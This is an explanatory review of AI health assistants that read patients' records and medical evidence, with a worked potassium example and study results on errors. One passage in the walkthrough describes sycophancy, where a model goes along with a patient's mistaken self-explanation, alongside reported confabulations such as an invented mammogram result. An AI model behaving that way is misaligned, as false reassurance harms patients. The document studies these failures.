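# AI assistants that combine a patient's record with medical evidence: safety, oversight and failure modes

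## What are these assistants and how do they work?

Medical AI assistants are programs that read a person's health record, search the medical literature and give advice in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce written answers. The health record contains a patient's diagnoses, medicines, test results and notes. It is usually an electronic health record held by a hospital or clinic, but patients can also gather copies from several providers into a personal health record they manage themselves. Chatbots have answered health questions for years, mostly using only what the user typed. In 2026, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all offered Americans products that connect to their health records.

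A patient-facing assistant answers or acts for patients directly, with or without a clinician watching. A clinician-facing assistant advises a doctor, nurse or other health professional, who decides what to do. The difference matters for safety because patients often lack the training that helps a professional doubt a bad answer.

### The products

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, as a separate space within ChatGPT, initially for a limited group of users (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). On July 23 the company began opening it to adults across the US, including those on the free plan, as "Health in ChatGPT". Users can connect Apple Health, records from supported US hospital systems, and accounts with One Medical (a primary-care chain that Amazon owns) or Function Health (which sells lab tests). According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 70%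 of early users' health conversations took place outside the separate space, so ChatGPT can now use the connected data in any conversation, with the user's permission. For example, a food allergy in the record can affect an answer about restaurants.

Amazon's Health AI, launched in January for One Medical members, also acts on the patient's behalf. It explains lab results, helps patients choose between a video visit, an appointment and urgent care, makes bookings and handles prescription renewals. Amazon has since extended it to its main shopping site. In March, Gross, Hames and colleagues (2026) announced Microsoft's service in *Introducing Copilot Health*. It can fetch records from more than 50,000 US hospitals and other providers through HealthEx, a company that collects records for patients. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, has used HealthEx since January for paying US subscribers. Google's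 assistant began as a fitness product. Thng (2026), in *Get a fuller picture with Fitbit's personal health coach*, promised that the coach would take in lab results, medications and visit history, and in May it left preview as the Google Health Coach.

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for hospitals, in January and ChatGPT for Clinicians in April. Since September, the hospital version has connected to Epic, a record system that many US hospitals use. Clinicians can ask about a patient's chart in ChatGPT, and Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources* reports that they can also do so from some screens in Epic. The connection can bring up recent lab results, medication changes and unresolved follow-ups, with pointers back to the chart, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Brings Epic Health Records to ChatGPT for Clinicians*.

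Clinical retrieval tools are products for clinicians that search medical sources for each question and base their answers on what they find. OpenEvidence, a US product that searches journal articles and guidelines, is a well-known example. Companies that make general-purpose assistants now offer similar tools. HTN's *OpenAI introduces EHR and public data integration into ChatGPT for Healthcare* describes direct access to PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers, and DailyMed, its collection of drug labels. Anthropic also offers healthcare organisations a PubMed connection.

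### From the record to the reply

In an invented example, a 67-year-old woman takes lisinopril for blood pressure and spironolactone for heart failure. Both drugs make the kidneys retain potassium. Yesterday's blood test put her potassium at 6.2 mmol/L, and most laboratories set the top of the normal range between 5.0 and 5.5. A level above 6 can disturb the heart's rhythm, sometimes without warning symptoms, so a clinician would normally want to act the same day by repeating the test (a damaged blood sample can give a falsely high reading), checking her kidneys, recording her heart's electrical activity and reconsidering both drugs. Unaware of the result or its risks, she asks an assistant why she is so tired.

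Her question does not mention potassium, and tiredness has dozens of ordinary causes. The right advice therefore depends on her potassium result being passed on at every step between the laboratory and the assistant's reply.

The assistant first has to obtain the record. Anthropic's *Using the HealthEx Connector in Claude* describes the process for one product. The user takes a selfie and photographs a government ID, authorises access for up to a year, logs in to the patient portal of each provider where HealthEx found records, adds any provider the search missed, and waits 10 to 30 minutes. She may skip a provider, and at Epic hospitals she may exclude whole kinds of data. The record can be incomplete if she leaves anything out. For example, if a heart clinic prescribes her spironolactone and she has forgotten her password there, the record will show only one of her two potassium-raising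 drugs. HealthEx's network also lacks some providers, as Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* acknowledges. Connections can expire too, and ChatGPT users must then reconnect the portal manually, according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*. The record may also be out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a medicine that stays on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. A test result from the day before may not have arrived yet.

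Next, software has to choose what goes into the model's input. A language model works from that input and what it learned in training, and the input has a maximum length. Decades of notes may not fit, and even when they do, the model can overlook one line among thousands. So the software selects the parts that seem relevant to the question. Privacy is another reason to be selective, and Anthropic tells users that Claude pulls only the data it needs for the specific question. This is a hazard for the tired patient, because the software has to decide what is relevant before anyone knows the answer. A search for tiredness might return her blood count, her thyroid test and the sleep data from her watch, but not her potassium result. ChatGPT may also answer without using the record at all. She can type "@Health" to ask for it, but she would first have to notice that it hadn't been used.

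The next step is retrieval. The system typically turns the question into a search of documents such as guidelines or papers, ranks the results and gives the model the best passages before it answers. Microsoft gives priority to credible health organisations, which it selects using principles from the National Academy of Medicine, and links to them in the reply. Good sources are little help if the search is for the wrong thing. A query about tiredness at 67 will return sound pages on sleep, anaemia and depression, but the guidance she needs will come up only if the query combines a potassium of 6.2 with the two drugs. The system can write that query only if the earlier steps kept all three facts.

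The model now writes the answer one fragment of text at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. This procedure does not guarantee that a sentence matches the record. The model may confabulate, which means stating as fact something that is not in its sources. For example, it may write that her potassium "has been stable" when the record holds no earlier test. It may report the 6.2 correctly but call it slightly raised and mention it only in the fourth paragraph, below the advice about bedtimes. If she adds that she has probably been overdoing it in the garden, it may agree with her; researchers call this tendency to go along with the user sycophancy. All of these errors can lead to false reassurance, where a person wrongly comes to believe that a problem is harmless or can wait.

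Some assistants can also take actions. Amazon's assistant can book an appointment for a patient or send a renewal request to a One Medical clinician, who reviews it before any prescription is issued. Amazon also sells clinics a service whose agents now handle incoming phone calls on their own, including bookings and prescription requests, according to *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026), which was reported from a trade conference in November. The same week, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* introduced agents that operate healthcare organisations' software. Other connections are deliberately limited. ChatGPT cannot edit a provider's records, and OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes a read-only link that cannot place orders or message patients.

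If the assistant requests more spironolactone for her and a busy clinician approves it, that is an error of commission, which means recommending or doing something that harms the patient or is inappropriate. If it instead books her a routine check-up, that is an error of omission, which means failing to recommend or do something the patient needed. She could spend three weeks at home with a dangerous potassium level, because the average wait for a nonurgent physical with a family doctor in US metropolitan areas is 23.5 days, according to a 2025 survey that Kayser cites. Omissions are harder to notice because a reply can leave out the one thing that mattered even when every sentence in it is true.

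The booking also involves triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where. Under-triage is advice that is less urgent than the case requires, such as a check-up in three weeks for someone who needs care sooner. Over-triage is advice that is too urgent, such as sending every tired person to an emergency department. It wastes money and crowds out sicker people, so a maker cannot make an assistant safe just by having it recommend more urgent care.

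The last step is escalation, which means passing the case to a human clinician or directing the patient to one. Amazon describes the most elaborate arrangement. One agent talks with the patient, others handle particular tasks, "auditor" agents review conversations as they happen, and "sentinel" agents watch over the whole system, with routes to human clinicians. Amazon says Health AI directs the customer to a person when it is uncertain about a clinical recommendation. That trigger is the weak point, because a system that never received the potassium result would have no reason to be uncertain. It would give a confident and sensible answer about sleep, and an auditor that checked only the conversation would find no fault with it. Her doctor might not see the exchange either, since Amazon does not automatically add these conversations to the medical record. In ChatGPT, escalation means telling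 the user to seek care, and the user decides whether to go.

A clinician-facing assistant goes through much the same steps, but the doctor starts with an advantage. The doctor is likely to ask what has changed since the last visit, which directs the assistant to new results, and knows what 6.2 means. The remaining risk is that the summary leaves the number out and the doctor trusts the summary. Automation bias is this tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. OpenAI's terms for the Epic link leave clinicians responsible for reviewing the underlying record, which is the work a summary is supposed to save. The patient's question may also reach software before it reaches any doctor. Anthropic offers Claude to care teams for sorting patients' messages by urgency, and a message that mentions only tiredness could easily be ranked near the bottom.

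### Information, judgment and diagnosis

"Spironolactone can raise potassium" is general information, true no matter who asks. "With your result and your two drugs, you should speak to a clinician today" is a clinical judgment about one person. "Your drugs have raised your potassium, and that is why you are tired" is a diagnosis because it names a condition and its cause. The patient is asking for a diagnosis, but she needs the clinical judgment most.

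All the makers disclaim diagnosis, though their wording differs slightly. OpenAI and Microsoft say their consumer products are not for diagnosis or treatment. Google also says Fitbit does not use medical records to "monitor" disease. Anthropic also rules out medical advice and treatment recommendations, while Amazon's disclaimer excludes diagnosis or treatment "without the support of a care provider". One reason for these disclaimers is that US regulators decide whether software counts as a medical device largely by its maker's intended use. Another is that nobody could responsibly diagnose this patient through chat alone, because the diagnosis depends on a repeat blood sample, a heart tracing and an examination.

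A disclaimer limits what the maker promises but has much less effect on what the model writes. Amazon offers to explain what symptoms might mean in the context of the customer's own health history, which is personal judgment on any ordinary reading. An assistant that declines to diagnose should still mention the potassium. It can tell the patient to call someone today without saying what is causing her tiredness.

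### How many people use them

About a third of American adults ask AI health questions. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in late February and early March and found that 32% had done so in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% ever use chatbots for health, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, which is close to what the disclaimers rule out. One in five use them to understand lab results, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor.

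Far fewer people give AI their own medical data. In KFF's poll, 41% of the people who had used AI for health, or 13% of all adults, had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. That was before OpenAI opened its record connections to the general public, so the share has probably grown. The invented patient's situation is common. Among users, 28% said a major reason they turned to AI was that their test results arrived before they could discuss them with a provider. Of those who asked AI about their physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider.

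People are warier of AI when their doctor uses it. In the same June survey, 60% said they were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*).

In the American Medical Association's late 2024 survey, 66% of physicians reported using some kind of AI in their work, up from 38% a year earlier. That figure is two years old and counts the use of tools that only write notes or translate, so it is a poor guide to how many physicians now ask an assistant about a patient's care.

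## Does access to the patient's record make the answers better?

Clinicians find an assistant's answers more helpful when it has access to the patient's record. It is much less clear that the answers are safer, because the record also gives the model more facts to misread.

The main test is Google's *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (Sayres, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 2,257 health questions and had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, answer each one three times. The first answer used no record. The second used a basic summary of about 270 words, listing the patient's age, sex, race, diagnoses and current medicines. The third used the full clinical notes, which averaged almost 13,000 words.

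The team matched the questions with 1,945 de-identified US records. Some questions came from patients' phone calls to their care teams, and the team matched these with the caller's own record, cut off at the date of the call. Others were web searches or templates of common chatbot questions, which language models paired with patients who might plausibly have asked them.

Clinicians graded the answers to 95 of the questions, and a language model (the "LLM judge") graded the answers to all of them. Both had access to the full record, whichever version of the answer they were grading.

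| Mean helpfulness (from −1 to 1) | No record | Basic summary | Full notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians, all 95 questions | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Clinicians, web searches (22) | −0.09 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Clinicians, chatbot templates (27) | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Clinicians, patient calls (46) | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| LLM judge, same 95 questions | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

One question, "How can I stop feeling dizzy?", was paired with a woman who was 13 weeks pregnant and whose record listed a threatened miscarriage. Without the record, Gemini suggested sitting down and drinking water, and its list of emergency signs left out bleeding. With the basic summary of her record, it linked the dizziness to possible blood loss and explained when she should go to the emergency room. She might not have thought to mention the miscarriage risk herself.

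The jump from 0.13 to about 0.5 may overstate the benefit somewhat, because graders who can see the record will mark down a generic answer. Gemini was also told to answer directly, explain its reasoning and consider other causes when it had the record, but received only the question when it didn't. When the team tried fuller instructions without the record, the answers improved only modestly, so the record probably accounts for most of the gain.

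The effect on safety is less clear. On overall harm, where 1 is the safest score, clinicians gave answers 0.72 without a record, 0.87 with the summary and 0.82 with the full notes, but none of these differences was statistically significant. On the narrower measure of likelihood of harm, answers with the full notes did score higher than those without a record (0.90 against 0.77). A sample of 95 questions could be too small to detect a real difference. The LLM judge found a significant safety gain across all the questions, but its ratings deserve less weight because it was probably missing faults that the clinicians saw. It gave full-record answers 0.95 for helpfulness, while the clinicians gave them 0.49.

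### Why more of the record did not help more

The clinicians scored answers based on the full notes slightly below those based on the basic summary, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For a typical question, most of the benefit of the record seems to come from the patient's diagnoses and medicines, which many patients could list themselves.

The other 12,000 words can still be useful, because an average barely reflects the rare question that depends on a single detail in them. The basic summary had no separate list of test results. For the invented patient with high potassium, it would have included both of her drugs but probably not her potassium result of 6.2.

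The clinicians' comments suggest that the scores also stayed flat because Gemini attempted more ambitious reasoning with the full notes, which gave them more to criticise. Asked about possible bronchitis, for example, it correctly found that the patient had a history of blood clots and took a combined contraceptive pill, and it listed both as reasons to see a doctor in person. But it did not point out that the pill was a concern for someone with that history.

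### Old data treated as current

Errors about time were the most common kind in the Google study. The LLM judge flagged them in 2.79% of the answers based on the summary and 5.74% of those based on the full notes. These percentages are rough, because Sayres and colleagues count 162 answers with time errors in the second group, which would be 7.2% of 2,257.

In one case, a patient asked in November about the results of a culture from the previous Saturday. Gemini correctly replied that the results weren't in the record yet, but added that the patient was "currently being treated" with an antibiotic. A doctor had prescribed that antibiotic in August for an abscess, and the course would have ended months earlier. The patient was also taking a drug that suppresses the immune system, so wrongly believing that treatment was under way could have been dangerous.

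Each note in a patient's record reflects what was known on the day it was written, and few are marked as out of date. A longer record contains more outdated statements, which probably explains why the error rate roughly doubled with the full notes.

Models also struggled with timing when the questions were much simpler. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested 14 downloadable models on 1,664 factual questions about 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. Most models could take in the whole record, so no information was lost in a retrieval step. The best, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 95.3% of the questions correctly. The models did well on facts that a report usually states outright, such as which breast had the tumour. They averaged only 62.8% on whether the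 patient had received treatment before surgery, with individual models ranging from 4.7% to 98.7%. Answering that question may require finding two events in different notes and putting them in order.

The 95.3% is somewhat inflated. The oncologist who wrote the correct answers did so twice, two months apart, and the team dropped the questions where the two answers differed, about one in eight. The prompt also listed the permitted answers, and the records were short, with a median of 1,792 words against 6,053 for the full notes in the Google study. However, Llama-3.1 dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better.

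Time errors may be fairly easy to reduce. Sayres and colleagues had another model revise every full-record answer that the judge had flagged, and time errors fell from 162 to 4. But the same judge counted the errors before and after, so the revised answers only had to pass that judge's check. Mismatches between the answer and the record fell less, from 57 to 23.

### Invented results, mixed-up facts and conflicts

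In the most alarming answer in the Google study, Gemini made up a mammogram result. A patient had asked for her results, and the basic summary Gemini was given contained none. Gemini reported a negative mammogram from three days earlier, described her breast density, and put her cancer risk below average. She was actually overdue for the test, and her sister had developed breast cancer at 43. When Gemini had the full notes, it correctly replied that there were no results and told her to schedule the mammogram if she hadn't had it.

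A partial record can therefore be worse than an obviously missing one, and commercial assistants often work from partial records too. A model needs some way to distinguish a test that was never done from one whose result is missing from the record it was given, and it needs to flag when it can't.

Professionals can also receive confabulated answers. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported hallucinations in eight of 107 cases where they used Google's research assistant AMIE. They used the word for errors that included invented facts, such as imaging findings that appeared nowhere in the source reports. AMIE often corrected itself when a cardiologist challenged it, but a patient would rarely know what to challenge.

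Misattribution is a subtler error because the model attaches a real fact to the wrong date, drug or person. Gemini's answer to one patient dated a scan that found a fibroid to 2019. The scan was from 2023, and the 2019 entry was for a smear test. Gemini also made arithmetic mistakes. One record listed 150 mg tablets, two to be taken twice a day, or 600 mg daily, but Gemini's answer gave 1,200 mg and described it as a common regimen.

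Sometimes the record contradicts itself. A pregnant woman asked whether she could take sinus medication, and her notes gave two incompatible dates for the pregnancy, one putting her at about 11 weeks and the other at nearly 17. Gemini wrote "approximately 18–19 weeks", which fitted neither, and did not mention the conflict. Its advice to avoid decongestants was still sound because her blood pressure was high. The mistake could have mattered with a drug whose safety depends on the stage of pregnancy. For questions from patient calls, the judge flagged unresolved conflicts in 1.31% of answers based on the summary and 3.17% of those based on the full notes, presumably because longer records contain more contradictions.

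### Right about the record, wrong about the patient

A model can read every fact in a patient's record correctly and still give poor advice. When one user asked how to treat skin redness, Gemini considered only conditions related to the basic summary of the user's record: hand dermatitis, lymphoedema (swelling from poor drainage of fluid) and allergic reactions. A model without the record would not have had this list to focus on. Gemini did not consider a new cause or clearly tell the user to see a doctor, and clinicians flagged the answer as potentially harmful.

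The most detailed study of this problem comes from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to review patients' medicines for clinicians, identify any safety problems and propose specific remedies. They chose 300 patients from a database covering 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside: 100 with a recognised warning sign for unsafe prescribing, 100 similar patients without one, and 100 from the wider population without warning signs. After removing 23 cases with poor data, they had an experienced clinician grade the model's output for the remaining 277.

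The clinician found that 206 patients had a problem that needed action, and the model had flagged all of them (100% sensitivity). It also correctly flagged nothing for 59 of the 71 patients who had no such problem. But it identified exactly the right problems in only 121 of the 206 patients, and it proposed a fully appropriate remedy for only 71 of those 121. Together with the 59 patients it correctly did not flag, that makes 130 fully correct reviews out of 277, or 46.9%.

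The 100% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the model succeeded at this first stage if it flagged anything in a patient who had some problem. The clinician also saw the model's output before judging the case, which makes agreement more likely. From repeated runs, Normand and colleagues estimated that the model's inconsistency should have limited overall agreement to about 88%, but the clinician agreed with it 95.7% of the time.

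The team then classified 178 failures across 148 patients. Of these, 153 were failures of context and 25 were factual errors. For example, the model misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of angina medicine, in three different ways, once as an opioid.

In 51 of these failures, the model was overconfident and should usually have looked for more information. For example, it advised withholding one patient's methotrexate because of an interaction with a painkiller, without recognising that the underlying disease might flare up and that a specialist should decide. In another 49, it applied standard guidance too rigidly, as when it advised restarting four heart medicines that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier. Thirty failures came from misunderstanding how British care works. For example, the model treated two strengths of ramipril as an accidental duplicate, although no single tablet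 provides the intended 3.75 mg. In the remaining 23, its goal was right but its plan was unsafe, such as stopping a woman's contraceptive pill before discussing an alternative.

The model had much more trouble with context than with knowledge partly because the records held only coded entries, with no free-text notes to explain why the 80-year-old had stopped her medicines or what she wanted from treatment. The test design also contributed, since the prompt required decisive action and the model could not ask for more information. The six-to-one ratio therefore shouldn't be taken as a fixed property of language models.

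But the design can't explain all the mistakes. The prompt included a warning that duplicate prescriptions are often deliberate and an instruction to consider whether a patient was near the end of life, yet the model still made mistakes about both. A newer model may well identify Monomil correctly, but it still won't be able to determine why someone stopped a drug if nobody recorded the reason.

The clinician who rated the failures judged that about 92% would have caused no harm or only mild harm if someone had followed the advice unchecked, and that 7.5% would have caused moderate harm. One could have caused severe harm because the model advised stopping verapamil immediately, without accounting for the drug's role in controlling the patient's heart rate. The model also did worse with complicated patients. Its average score fell from 0.83 for people on up to four medicines to 0.65 for those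 on 15 or more, the group for whom a medicines review is most useful.

### Answers that change with the wording

Saukkoriipi's Finnish team asked every question twice, changing the wording but not the meaning. The best model's two answers agreed 97.3% of the time. In 16 cases, or 0.96% of the questions, it answered one wording correctly and made a clinically significant error on the other. The team had set the models to give identical answers to identical inputs, so the differences came from the wording alone.

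At that rate, a clinician who asked 200 such questions a week would get about two answers in which a serious error depended on how the question was phrased, with nothing to indicate which two. For the original wording alone, an oncologist judged 48 of the 1,664 answers (2.9%) to be wrong in a clinically significant way.

Even the same wording can produce different results when a model's settings allow some randomness. In the NHS study, the team ran the model ten times on each patient. When the model initially found no problems with a patient's medicines, it reached the same result in only 62.9% of the later runs, so a clear result depended partly on chance.

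### Summaries that leave things out

Hospitals use these models to summarise records on a large scale. An Epic spokesperson said the company's patient summaries were used over 16 million times a month, according to a January news report reposted by the Connecticut Hospital Association (2026).

In recent hospital use, the usual fault in AI summaries of patient records has been omission. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl and colleagues, 2026) collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries by a tool inside Epic. The physicians were often positive, but they reported 46 omissions and only five hallucinations. Another 27 comments concerned limits on how much text the tool could handle. According to a trial registration reproduced by Syfrah, the limit for Epic's tool is 24,000 characters or 30 notes. The character limit is roughly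 4,000 words, which is shorter than the median record in the Google study. The tool selects recent notes unless the clinician picks others, so an important older note may never reach the model.

A ten-week pilot at a 24-bed Stanford unit found a similar pattern. Each morning, 11 physicians received AI drafts of their patients' discharge summaries, which tell the next doctor what happened in hospital. According to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), feedback on 100 drafts recorded omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. Physicians saw no potential for harm in 88 summaries, mild potential in 21 and moderate potential in one. The summary rated moderate failed to mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of antibiotics and was taking more only to prevent something else. Independent reviewers later decided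 that it posed no risk. The drafts also included details that busy doctors might miss, such as one patient's anaemia, which was not central to the hospital stay but which the family doctor needed to know about.

Summaries written for patients carry some risk too. In *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, clinicians reviewed summaries that an assistant had written from 30 people's health information, lab results and wearable data. They judged that 83% had little or no potential for harm, 15% mild potential and 2% moderate to severe potential.

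*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation of GPT-4's emergency-department summaries, in which 42% contained hallucinations and 47% contained omissions. The drop in hallucinations to 2% at Stanford is encouraging, though the tasks and methods were different. Experts don't fully agree on which statements are unsupported. In *CARE* (Bedi and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians marked unsupported statements in the same texts, and their agreement ranged from 0.44 to 0.80 across three datasets, on a scale where 1 means identical marking.

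Reported omission rates depend even more on how thoroughly reviewers search, because they have to go back to the record to find a missing fact. Lin and colleagues built a tool to help with this search, training it on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in the notes a doctor would include in a summary. It then lists sentences that seem important but are missing from an AI summary. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, at least one of them confirmed 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary. This suggests that the physicians in the other studies, who had no such list, missed many omissions. The tool costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary and takes under 20 seconds. But because it was trained on doctors' past summaries, it is likely to miss information they habitually left out.

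## Do the assistants apply current medical evidence correctly?

Current models follow medical recommendations in most written test cases. They do worse when the recommendations have changed recently or differ between countries, and web search closes only part of that gap.

A model's training cannot include guidelines published after it ends, and the usual remedy is retrieval. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a common design. Software cuts the source texts into short passages, converts each passage and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. When a guideline changes, the maker can replace the document without retraining the model. Readers can also check the answer against the retrieved passages.

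An assistant may fail to apply current medical evidence correctly because its search misses the right source, the source it finds is outdated or retracted, the passage does not support the sentence that cites it, or a sound guideline is wrong for the particular patient.

### How closely do plans follow recommendations?

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest test, which Google ran with the publisher BMJ. The team built patient cases from BMJ Best Practice, a regularly updated reference work for clinicians. Gemini 3 Flash turned each article into lists of diagnoses, tests and complications, plus a treatment tree that branches on details such as severity, other illnesses and earlier treatment. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, one branch leads to an electric shock for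 an unstable patient and another to drugs for a stable one. Gemini then wrote cases for individual branches, with criteria for a good answer, and automated checks compared them with the original article. The team sampled 3,200 of the 32,621 US cases, split equally between diagnosis, tests, treatment and complications.

An LLM judge scored each plan on a four-point scale of clinical appropriateness:

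| Score | Rating | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Adherent or acceptable | Follows the recommendation or a reasonable alternative, such as a similar drug |
| 3 | Minor deviation | Safe but not ideal, such as leaving out routine monitoring |
| 2 | Moderate deviation | An important omission or poor choice, but no immediate risk of severe harm |
| 1 | Major deviation | A contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed life-threatening warning sign |

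Without any sources, the share of plans scoring 4 ranged from 71.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 83.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Web search added only 0.8 percentage points on average. Having the model draft four plans and merge them added 2.2 points, and combining this with web search added 2.8. When the team gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the exact section of the article that the case came from, 96.2% of its plans scored 4, so most of its failures seem to come from lacking the right text rather than being unable to apply it. Major deviations stayed below 1% in every setup.

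Gemini models wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers, which may have favoured them. The grading model gave the same score as physicians on 178 of 200 plans, but the physicians had rated only one of those plans a major deviation, which is far too few to show whether the model reliably recognises dangerous advice.

Nine primary care doctors also wrote plans for 200 cases, and 50.5% of their plans scored 4. After they saw Gemini's plans and revised their own, 70.0% scored 4. Some of the gain may come from taking a second look, since no group revised its plans without AI. The scoring also favours long checklists, because a model can list every possible test without penalty, while a doctor has reasons to leave some out.

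### When the search misses the right source

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) listed the facts needed to adequately answer each of 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of US medical licensing exams. Medical experts then checked the 16 passages that a typical retrieval system found for each question. Only 21.8% of the passages contained any of the necessary facts, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 did.

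The system ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, but the evidence a doctor needs may not resemble it. The system also sometimes retrieves irrelevant passages because they are superficially similar to the question. When a user asked whether poison ivy is contagious, it retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the small model Llama-3.1-8B used them in its answer.

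Search is least accurate when the patient's condition is unknown. Bergamaschi's team had Gemini 3.8 Flash choose up to five BMJ articles by title. Its choices included the right article in 97.3% of treatment cases, where the condition is usually known, but in only 56.1% of diagnosis cases. Many patients who ask an assistant about a symptom don't yet have a diagnosis.

Irrelevant passages can also make a good model worse. With ordinary retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were fully factual fell from 68% to 62%, and the newer GPT-5.4 lost 5.0 points of accuracy on published clinical cases. Kim and colleagues then had the model reason about the case before searching, and trained a filter to remove irrelevant passages. All nine models tested did better with these changes than with ordinary retrieval, but the two strongest did no better than without retrieval.

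*Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* (Wang and Chen, 2026) found a much larger benefit from retrieval. The four models tested answered about 90% of questions based on structured guidelines correctly, but only 50–60% of those based on systematic reviews, which pool the studies on a question. Supplying the top three articles from a PubMed search increased accuracy by 23%. This finding is compatible with Kim's if retrieval helps mainly with facts that a model doesn't already know. Kim's test questions covered mostly established medicine, so they probably understate the value of retrieval for new guidelines and local hospital rules.

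### Outdated guidelines

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 721 multiple-choice questions based on real changes between editions of a guideline. Each question offered the current recommendation, the old one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the old one 15.1% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B chose the old one 25.3% of the time.

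Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. This is probably because thousands of documents repeat an established recommendation, while few mention a new one. A recent cutoff is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers will reflect recent guidance. Adding one set of search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy by 5.6 points, but adding another lowered it by 3.2 points. In one failure, the tools found the correct guideline but also conflicting web pages, and the model answered incorrectly.

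Bergamaschi and colleagues tested newer models on 630 cases where the BMJ advice had recently changed. Without sources, an average of 70.9% of the models' plans followed the current advice. Web search raised this by 4.6 points and the revised article raised it by 15.0, but every model scored lower with the superseded article than with no source. A clinic that leaves an old protocol in its assistant's library could therefore get worse plans than one with no library.

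*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a cancer drug that European urology guidelines advised doctors to consider in 2024. A model that still follows that advice could steer a patient towards a drug without a confirmed survival benefit and delay a better option or entry into a clinical trial. It could also cite evidence that met the earlier standard, which would make the mistake harder to spot.

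### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers when error or misconduct makes them unreliable, but copies and citations stay online. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted articles, most of them medical. For each article, they asked the tools to give an overview of the topic, list relevant papers, summarize the article, say whether the journal had retracted it, and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, responding correctly to all five requests for eight articles. Three tools built for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did so for none.

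The overview and paper-list questions are closest to ordinary use, because clinicians rarely ask about a retraction unless they already suspect one. On these questions, the tools included the retracted article without a warning for two to eight of the 15 topics. The researchers assessed OpenEvidence separately because it covered only some of the articles. It did well on overviews but poorly at identifying retractions.

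These tests date from mid-2025, and paid or newer versions may do better. The harm also varies by paper. The 15 included Andrew Wakefield's discredited 1998 paper on vaccines and autism, but also a Mediterranean diet trial whose authors later republished it with a corrected analysis and similar conclusions.

*AI misuse of retracted literature* reports worse results from 93 questions, each based on a retracted stem-cell paper. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted work in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. DeepSeek's figure may be low because it failed to find the papers, not because it recognised that they were retracted. Checking each reference against a retraction database before showing the answer would be more dependable than relying on the model to identify retracted papers.

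### Citations that don't support the answer

A reader needs to know whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and whether it applies to the person asking. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that an ordinary list of links mainly helps the reader check that the source exists.

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced SourceCheckup, an early automated test that measures the share of individual statements supported by at least one cited source, and the share of whole answers in which every statement is supported. An answer with nine supported statements out of ten scores 90% on the first measure but fails the second. The second measure is more useful when the unsupported statement gives the dose.

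In Kim's study, only 41.3% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant, and 43.0% of those that Llama-3.1-8B cited. This measure is strict, because a passage counted as relevant only if it contained one of the essential facts, so a citation could fail and still support a minor sentence. But some failures mattered, as when GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used 400 mg but had not examined which dose was safe.

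11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's came from the model itself rather than the search. The researchers checked a sample of these and could not confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed.

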